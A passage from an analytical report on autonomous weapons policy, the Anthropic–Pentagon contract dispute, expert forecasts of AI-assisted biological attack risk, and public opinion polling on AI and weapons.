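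Supporters of limits argue that states can agree on them most easily before their armies depend on a weapon. The ICRC cites a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. But armies had little need for lasers designed to blind people, whereas drones that can complete an attack despite jamming are already valuable in Ukraine. The ICRC also cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack.

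Guterres also objects on moral grounds and has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). An ICRC expert argued that autonomous weapons that target people reduce human life to data and sensor readings. Sceptics reply that being killed by an artillery shell is no more dignified. Supporters of a ban can answer that a person at least decided where to aim the shell. Better technology cannot settle the moral objection, which would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

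### Human control and human judgement

Many supporters of a treaty say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase from 2013, but states have never agreed on a definition. It can cover weapons that fire without a person approving every shot. Under the ICRC's proposal, control comes largely from limits on use. For example, someone can roughly foresee the result of sending a weapon to search one square kilometre of open country for tanks for 20 minutes, but not of sending it over a city for nine hours.

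The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The directive divides weapons into three types according to the operator's role:

| Type of weapon | Common name | What the operator does |
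|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets |
| Supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Can monitor the weapon and halt its attacks |
| Fully autonomous | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets |

US policy permits all three, although news reports often claim that it bans the last. Under the directive, human judgement means that a person decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determines that this use is careful and lawful. The weapon may then choose its own targets. The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation.

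The directive also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. If machine learning or anything else changes how it operates, it must go through testing again. Weapons covered by an extra review need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

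The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (March 2026). The debate over its wording continued in July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update. The Secretary of Defense must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but does not need their permission. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this approval does not make them law.

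The directive and the ICRC's proposal both require weapons to be predictable and set limits on how long and where they operate, so they have more in common than the public argument suggests. They differ mainly over weapons that target people, which the directive allows, and over whether a government should be free to change its own rules.

### The case against a new treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty point out that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon the attacker uses. A detailed ban written for today's technology might also rule out a future system that would spare civilians. Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American declaration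 on the responsible military use of AI.

Most governments at the November 2026 conference replied that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. National review also leaves each government to judge its own weapons, usually in secret. A conscientious government may do this well, but its neighbours cannot tell whether it has.

American officials have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. The Pentagon is already preparing for more autonomy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set deadlines in December for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

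The military case for autonomous weapons is strong when an enemy can jam radio links, because a weapon that has to wait for permission to attack may then be useless. This is a good reason to build autonomous weapons that attack radars, missiles and vehicles, and the two-tier treaty would allow many of them. But drones in Ukraine often attack individual soldiers, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would take away a capability armies value.

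Others argue that autonomy could spare civilians. A 2018 US government paper suggests that automated targeting could let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A machine also has no fear of death, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. The ICRC answers that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Neither argument is conclusive, because the US paper describes what weapons could do, and the ICRC's observation does not show how many civilians would have died if the same armies had used older weapons.

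### Whether software can follow the laws of war

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. People are much harder to classify than radars, because fighters may wear ordinary clothes and the law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

Accuracy in tests can be misleading because the share of targets who are civilians also depends on who is in the area. Suppose software classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99 per cent of the time. Among 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would select 891 fighters and one civilian as targets. In a town with 100 fighters and 4,900 civilians, it would select 99 fighters and 49 civilians, about a third of its targets. Restricting where armed forces use the weapon could therefore save more lives than improving the software.

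Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A camera can't measure that advantage, because it depends on the commander's plans. Opponents of a treaty reply that the machine doesn't have to make this judgement, because a commander can make it before launch, as with a long-range missile.

That answer works only while the situation stays roughly the same. If civilians have a 2 per cent chance of entering the target area in any given hour, the chance that some have arrived is 2 per cent after one hour but 17 per cent after nine hours, which is how long a Harpy can circle. Time limits are therefore a reasonable response, and both the ICRC's proposal and the American directive include them in some form.

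### Who answers for unlawful deaths

Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could create gaps in accountability. A machine cannot stand trial, and war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. A commander who used a properly tested weapon in good faith may have had neither, and the programmer may not have known that the attack would take place.

Supporters of existing law answer that whoever chose to use the weapon is responsible for that choice, and that a state is responsible for what its forces do. Both claims are true, but the result may be compensation without punishment. Nobody stood trial after the American warship shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

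That case shows that human decisions can leave the same gap. Autonomy could widen that gap by dividing a decision among a commander, a manufacturer and the people who chose the training data. Secure records of who set the target profile and what the sensors detected would help investigators, whether or not there is a treaty.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

A software update can make a drone autonomous after inspectors have left, so an army could keep a human approval step in its drones until the first day of a war and then remove it. A treaty might still discourage the army from buying, training with or exporting autonomous weapons, but it would give other countries little warning that the approval step was about to be removed.

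Supporters of a treaty can reply that it may be useful even without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and such weapons have not become common. The Biological Weapons Convention is less encouraging because the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. The value of an unverified ban depends partly on how much a cheater would gain. A few hidden drones would make little difference in a war, but an army that secretly prepared to switch 100,000 drones to full autonomy might gain a decisive advantage.

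Voluntary norms have the same problem, since no country can check that its rivals carry out honest national reviews. They are less risky for a government mainly because they don't require it to give anything up.

### Whether speed makes escalation likelier

Machines that react within seconds could escalate a mistake into a battle before anyone understands what has happened. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British jet and an American jet as missiles, and its batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to consider a computer warning of an American nuclear attack, and he correctly judged it to be false. A faster system might not allow time for that judgement.

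Even rare errors matter if rival autonomous weapons meet often. Suppose two countries' autonomous patrols meet 100 times a day, and one encounter in 100,000 ends in a mistaken shot. The chance of at least one such shot within a year is about 31 per cent. Human crews make mistakes too, but they may be able to call their headquarters before firing again.

Removing people can also reduce the pressure to retaliate. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone had remote pilots, so the case is evidence about uncrewed aircraft, not about machines that choose targets. No known war has begun because of an autonomous weapon, and the evidence is too limited to show which effect would be stronger.

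### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and support there has been much broader. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria introduced with 43 co-sponsors. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in opposing this one. Voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

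Supporters hoped that the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 would start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the week. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but Jurist reports the same outcome.

| When | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
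| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly codifying existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate". The final decision gives the CCW's expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

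The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ambassador has a point, because the group now has to write an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still block anything binding.

Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will now have to act outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions that way, and no single country could veto them. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A separate agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise be stricter and quicker to reach, but might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

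### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A related dispute in the United States concerns whether an AI company may set its own limits. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic accepted almost all military uses of Claude but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

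Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI models are too unreliable and that proper oversight does not yet exist. He also wrote that the department had turned down Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. This position is much closer to the directive's testing requirements than to the ICRC's moral objection.

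The department thought lawful military decisions belonged to the government. In its January memorandum, it argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Officials also considered Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

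In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. That is a reasonable worry for a commander whose plans depend on the software. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation.

The claim that existing policy made Anthropic's restriction unnecessary is weak for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them. This also helps explain the department's objection, since a private company would have been setting a stricter rule than the elected government had chosen. The immediate military stakes were unclear. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

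On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

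In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other two to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude. The dissenting judge had earlier called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

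Even before that ruling, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A supplier's conditions limit a government only until it finds another supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

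## How likely experts think an AI-assisted biological attack is

Unlike autonomous weapons, an AI-assisted epidemic has no publicly known precedent, so estimates of its likelihood depend on judgement. Biologists, security specialists and superforecasters typically put the likelihood at a fraction of 1 per cent a year, rising to around 1 per cent if AI gains certain abilities, but individual estimates vary widely.

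### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

The largest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute, which studies how to make better predictions, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that tests in early 2026 had found particular abilities in LLMs.

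| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. In the case where half of non-experts could make a virus, the experts expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Those safeguards would require companies to keep the most capable models closed and make their protections hard to get round, and major economies to make DNA suppliers screen every customer and order. Neither condition holds at the end of 2026, because some open-weight models outscore experts on virology tests and the new American screening policy covers only federally funded buyers. The figure of 0.4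 per cent is therefore based on protections that governments and companies have not put in place.

The second figure in the table is higher than the third, which is odd because an AI system that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus would be far more dangerous than one that did well on a written test. The difference may be noise, since the median of 46 answers is not very precise. Alternatively, experts may respond to any alarming result with a figure a little above 1 per cent, in which case the estimates are weak evidence of which abilities matter most.

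The institute's definition of "human-caused" also includes accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory. A forecaster who believes that one accident in the past century caused an epidemic of this size would start from about 1 per cent a year before considering terrorism. The 0.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is closer to what AI might add, although some of that increase could come from accidents if AI led more amateurs to work with viruses.

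Yearly risks this small are easier to judge over a longer period. If the risk is the same every year, 0.3 per cent a year becomes about 3 per cent over ten years, and 1.5 per cent becomes about 14 per cent. (In the second case, the chance of getting through all ten years safely is 0.985 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.86.) But the experts gave estimates only for 2028, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant while AI and the defences against misuse are changing. If it were 0.3 per cent a year for five years and 1.5 per cent a year for the next five, the ten-year risk would be about 9 per cent.

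### Abilities that arrived early

Most participants thought LLMs would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams and found it had already matched the best one by April 2025. This result also weakens the earlier objection that models had outscored only virologists working alone. The institute thinks LLMs had probably also gained a second ability, giving good long answers to questions about biological threats.

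A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and the risk given a certain ability at 1.5 per cent, can give the ability at most a one in five chance of existing in time, because a fifth of 1.5 is already 0.3. Those estimates were consistent with expecting the ability after 2030. Now that it exists, a consistent forecaster has to either raise the overall estimate to 1.5 per cent or conclude that the ability matters less than it seemed to.

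A later survey suggests that most forecasters would choose the second option. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the best team. Their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys questioned different groups, so the result doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that the 1.5 per cent figure should not be read as experts' current estimate of the risk.

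The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. At constant risk, those figures amount to about one chance in 2,000 and one in ten over ten years. People who disagree this much could reasonably support very different policies, even if they agree about everything a model can do.

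### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

Nobody can check within a few years whether a forecast of a rare epidemic was right, but the same 77 people also predicted how many beginners in each group of Active Site's trial would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
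| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the other two groups. Virologists, who know the most about the work, made the largest errors. Like the Soviet weapons scientist described earlier, they may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. They also mostly teach students who chose laboratory work and can ask for help, whereas the trial's participants had no teacher.

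The groups are small, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest more than three-quarters of the time, so this ranking is likely but far from certain.

The virologists erred mainly in predicting how often beginners would succeed, rather than how much AI would help them. Their median forecasts imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by ten percentage points, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters' imply a rise of eight points, which would double their lower starting figure. Both groups expected a benefit that the trial did not detect, so the results do not show that superforecasters understand AI's effect on laboratory work much better than virologists do.

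Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, even though the forecasters had expected LLM users to succeed about five times as often as they did.

A small change is reasonable because a trial with beginners provides little evidence about accidents, states or trained scientists, all of which contribute to the estimate. If half of the original 0.3 per cent came from those sources, the trial could affect only the other 0.15 percentage points, and a fall of 0.1 points would remove two-thirds of that. Forecasters may also have expected the models of 2028 to be much more helpful than those of 2025.

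Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18 per cent before they learned it and 0.10 per cent afterwards. This is some reason to prefer the lower estimates, but predicting how students will do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting whether somebody will attempt mass murder.

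The forecasters' estimates were closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk under two possible results of a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of LLM users and 5 per cent of the others succeeded, and 1.3 per cent if half of the participants succeeded. They did not expect either result soon. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7 per cent of LLM users would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

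Those predictions may be too low, because newer models avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues later found in the trial's records. Forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on virology tests and overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. A forecast that only corrects for the latest error could easily be wrong again.

### A model of attacks by very small groups

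A single overall probability makes it hard to see why people disagree. Righetti, who did this work at the research organisation GovAI, instead divided the risk into the six quantities introduced earlier. This method produces estimates that about 89,000 people could make a virus without AI coaching and 981,000 could with it. Multiplying the yearly risk by the last quantity, the likely number of deaths, gives an average yearly death toll.

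If AI coached people through laboratory work and planning, the average toll would rise from about 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. If AI also helped people find viruses capable of causing a pandemic, the average toll would reach about 52,000, even though the yearly risk would rise only from about 1 to 1.3 per cent.

The evidence is strongest for the number of people with relevant degrees and weakest for how many of them would attempt an attack. Righetti varied the estimates to test how much this matters. Raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10 per cent keeps the estimated average below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising the share of them willing to attack to one in a million keeps it below 33,000. Doing both raises it above 100,000. The result therefore depends partly on whether few people want such a weapon, as sceptics argue, and whether easier methods would attract more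 of them, as others reply.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025 and entered their own estimates. Righetti chose experts with differing views, including Kathleen Vogel, the scholar of the Soviet programme. The reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1 per cent without AI coaching and 0.6 per cent with it, somewhat below Righetti's estimates of 0.15 and 1 per cent. But the reviewers had read a draft that explained Righetti's reasoning, which probably drew their estimates closer to Righetti's.

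Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. Each reviewer was supposed to be 90 per cent sure that their range contained the true value, so at least one range in every such pair must be wrong. The uncertainty also grows as the model multiplies more quantities together. The high end of the reviewers' typical range was about ten times the low end for the number of capable people, about a hundred times for the risk of an epidemic, and about a thousand times for deaths.

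Righetti's figures look similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's but measure something different. Righetti's model covers only deliberate attacks by at most five people and counts any resulting epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The institute's estimates also include accidents and attacks by states or larger groups, but only count epidemics that kill more than 100,000. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because the institute recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers in its own study.

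### What weapons specialists expect

The Institute for Security and Technology survey mentioned earlier had 111 respondents, but its figure of 70 per cent comes from the 25 who answered the optional questions about chemical and biological weapons (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Most of those 25 were specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

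Of these, 33 per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, and 37 per cent expected it to do so within two to three years. Three people, or 12 per cent, thought it was unlikely ever to do so. The first two groups together made up 70 per cent of respondents, but even if the respondents had been a random sample of specialists, the true share among all specialists could be anywhere from about half to 85 per cent.

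The respondents were not a random sample, because the institute found people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. All were based in the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The survey was paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The sponsor's views do not make the answers false, but they are a reason to want a similar result from a survey it did not fund.

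The question also doesn't specify how large an increase counts as meaningful. Someone who expects the yearly risk to rise from 0.001 to 0.003 per cent and someone who expects it to rise from 1 to 3 per cent could both call the increase meaningful. The survey is therefore better evidence of whether specialists think the risk is rising or falling than of how large they think it is.

The group was less united on other questions. Fifty-two per cent thought AI would help attackers more than defenders with these weapons, 12 per cent thought the reverse, and the rest expected a rough balance or were unsure. In written comments, some respondents found AI-designed pathogens alarming in themselves. Others thought production and delivery were still the real obstacles, and one called design "not nearly as important" as the ability to grow, store and spread an organism. Respondents also disagreed about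 whether small groups or states were the main threat.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the report, was surprised by how many agreed that the risk was rising. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, she said she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in wet labs. Security specialists may see a danger that biologists overlook, or they may know less about how often experiments fail. Laboratory experience may not settle the matter, since the virologists predicted the trial's results poorly.

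### Disagreement before language models

Experts disagreed about the likelihood of biological attacks long before LLMs. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson et al., 2015) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. The experts did not reach a consensus on how likely a large attack was. Boddie and colleagues called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty", although policymakers need it to judge how much to restrict legitimate research. The study came out seven years before ChatGPT, so disagreement about AI can explain only part of today's range of estimates.

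Some earlier forecasts were far higher than today's. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts estimated a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether such an attack happened depends on what counts as one.

In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. No mass-casualty terrorist attack with such a weapon followed. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* notes that the commission's report arguably did not support the prediction, which may have encouraged the view that people exaggerate the biological threat. One failed prediction proves little, since an event with a 55 per cent chance fails to happen 45 per cent of the time,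 but it is a reason to be cautious about confident official warnings.

Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed before the current debate began. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from an earlier tournament, which asked for the chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pandemic would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median specialist in biological risk said 10.25 per cent. Only about one superforecaster in ten gave a figure that high, and about one in ten put the chance at roughly zero.

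The tournament specialists' estimate of 10.25 per cent is about 0.14 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century. That is nearly half the yearly risk in the 2025 study, even though the tournament question was about a disaster that would kill at least 80 million people, not 100,000. Either they were much more worried than the specialists in the later study, or people answer differently when a question covers 80 years instead of one.

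### Who answers these surveys

The essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that none of these studies shows what a typical expert thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 study, and only 46, or 3 per cent, completed it. The invitation told them it would take five to 15 hours. People who think the danger is negligible may have been less willing to spend that long on it, in which case the median is too high.

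The low response could have biased the sample towards worried experts, but a sceptic might also give up a day to explain why others are wrong. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record in predicting political events, gave answers similar to the experts', which is mildly reassuring about bias. The essay's criticism applies more strongly to the earlier tournament, because the organisers looked for experts through groups already concerned about human extinction.

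A smaller study avoided some of these problems. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra and colleagues (2026) chose biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland based on their qualifications and publications. Thirteen of the 25 people they approached took part, a much higher response rate. According to the essay, these experts were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones. The study left out AI specialists, so its findings are more informative about biological threats in general than about what AI adds to them.

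The essay calls for a large survey of virologists and biosecurity experts, chosen regardless of how concerned they are. One reader suggested asking virologists specific questions, such as whether beginners could carry out key laboratory techniques, instead of how much they fear a pandemic. Researchers could then compare some of the answers with trial results and give more weight to the people who predicted those results well. This check would be especially important for virologists' answers about beginners.

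## What the public knows and fears about AI and weapons

Pollsters rarely ask the public how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is. They more often ask whether people worry about AI in general or support a particular rule. The answers show that most Americans are uneasy about AI and want limits on it, but they reveal little about whether people have thought about biological weapons. Polls are more informative about military AI because pollsters ask about it directly.

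Awareness of a risk means having heard of it. Salience means that the risk comes to mind without a prompt, for example when a pollster asks an open-ended question about what worries someone about AI. Concern means worrying about the risk when a pollster names it. Many polls measure none of these, only which policy people prefer.

The same people can give very different results on each measure. Suppose that 30 people in 100 have heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but only two would mention it unprompted. If a pollster then described the danger to all 100, 70 might say they were worried, because people can start worrying about something as soon as they hear of it. A headline saying that 70 per cent fear AI-made biological weapons would be accurate, although most of those 70 had never heard of the danger before the poll.

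*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, similarly warns that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it and from what they do. It adds that results depend heavily on how questions are worded and ordered and on who answers them.

### Awareness

No public poll appears to have asked people whether they have heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Awareness of AI itself is high, but someone can use a chatbot every day without hearing about its abilities in virology. Nearly eight in ten American adults had heard at least a moderate amount about AI by early 2026, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, which describes a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released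 in March, 45 per cent of adults said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 19 per cent said they knew hardly anything.

*AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, as saying that the issue "flies under the radar for most Americans". A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the world was not taking his company's warnings seriously. Both may have been right, but they were giving opinions, and both were trying to draw attention to the danger.

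A poll could measure awareness cheaply, but people sometimes claim to have heard of things they haven't. A pollster could check for this by including an invented danger among the real ones. If 35 per cent said they had heard of the biological risk and 15 per cent said the same of the invented one, true awareness of the biological risk would be about 24 per cent, assuming that people who had not heard of it falsely claimed to at the same 15 per cent rate.

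### What people bring up themselves

The best evidence on which AI risks people have in mind is indirect. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study that the organisation Clearer Thinking carried out in October 2025. The researchers compiled a list of 16 worries about AI from internet searches and from what they had heard people say. The list included job losses, misinformation, superintelligence and "slaughterbots" (weaponised AI drones), but not biological weapons.

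Travis M. also names four concerns that became more prominent during the study, too late for the list, including a possible stock-market bubble and the effects of data centres on local communities. Biological weapons are not among those either. The list did include an obscure worry, that AI systems might suffer, so the omission suggests that people seldom raised AI-assisted biological weapons in ordinary discussion. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not count how often people mentioned each worry, and another team might have compiled a different list.

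The study then asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about each item from 0 to 4. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. Weaponised drones averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), but clearly below the top three. Nobody rated biological weapons, so the study can't show whether people would worry about them more or less than about drones.

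People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between answers about two dangers was 0.48, which means that answers about one accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in answers about another. An answer about a particular danger therefore partly reflects how someone feels about AI as a whole. To learn whether people fear biological weapons in particular, a pollster would have to ask the same people about other dangers too.

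### Why Seismic's biosecurity result is hard to interpret

In 2025 Seismic surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland about the effects they expected from AI over the next five years. Of the areas listed, they expected AI to benefit "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" most. People with high incomes were more optimistic about this than others. Many biosecurity specialists fear that AI will make engineered pandemics more likely, so the public might seem to believe the opposite.

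But the wording combines deliberate attacks with natural disease, and it refers to preventing harm. Someone who remembers COVID-19 may think of faster vaccines and never consider terrorism. Respondents also expected AI to improve healthcare by a similar amount, which would make sense if they saw pandemic prevention as part of medicine. Some may not have known what "biosecurity" means.

Even a respondent who thought of both could not express both views in one answer. Suppose one person scores the benefit of AI-designed vaccines at +4 and the danger of AI-assisted attacks at −2, while another expects a benefit of +2 and no danger. Both would report a net effect of +2, although only the first fears biological weapons. The result is good evidence that people expect AI to help with disease, but almost no evidence about how much they fear its misuse.

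The respondents also rated biosecurity and pandemic prevention low as a present-day problem, above only AI itself. Concern can look much higher when a poll asks about terrorism. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports a March poll in which only 9 per cent of American voters thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, and about a third thought it was not prepared at all. According to The Daily Signal, bioterrorism also ranked above Russia, China and border security among the fears of the 800 voters polled.

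That poll did not ask about AI. It took place during the war with Iran, and its sponsor, Defend Forgotten America, campaigns for rural areas and small cities. Still, the poll suggests that many people readily worry about biological attacks when a pollster uses the word "bioterrorism". A better version of Seismic's question would separate whether AI will help prevent natural outbreaks from whether it will help someone cause an outbreak deliberately.

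### Polls that name biological weapons

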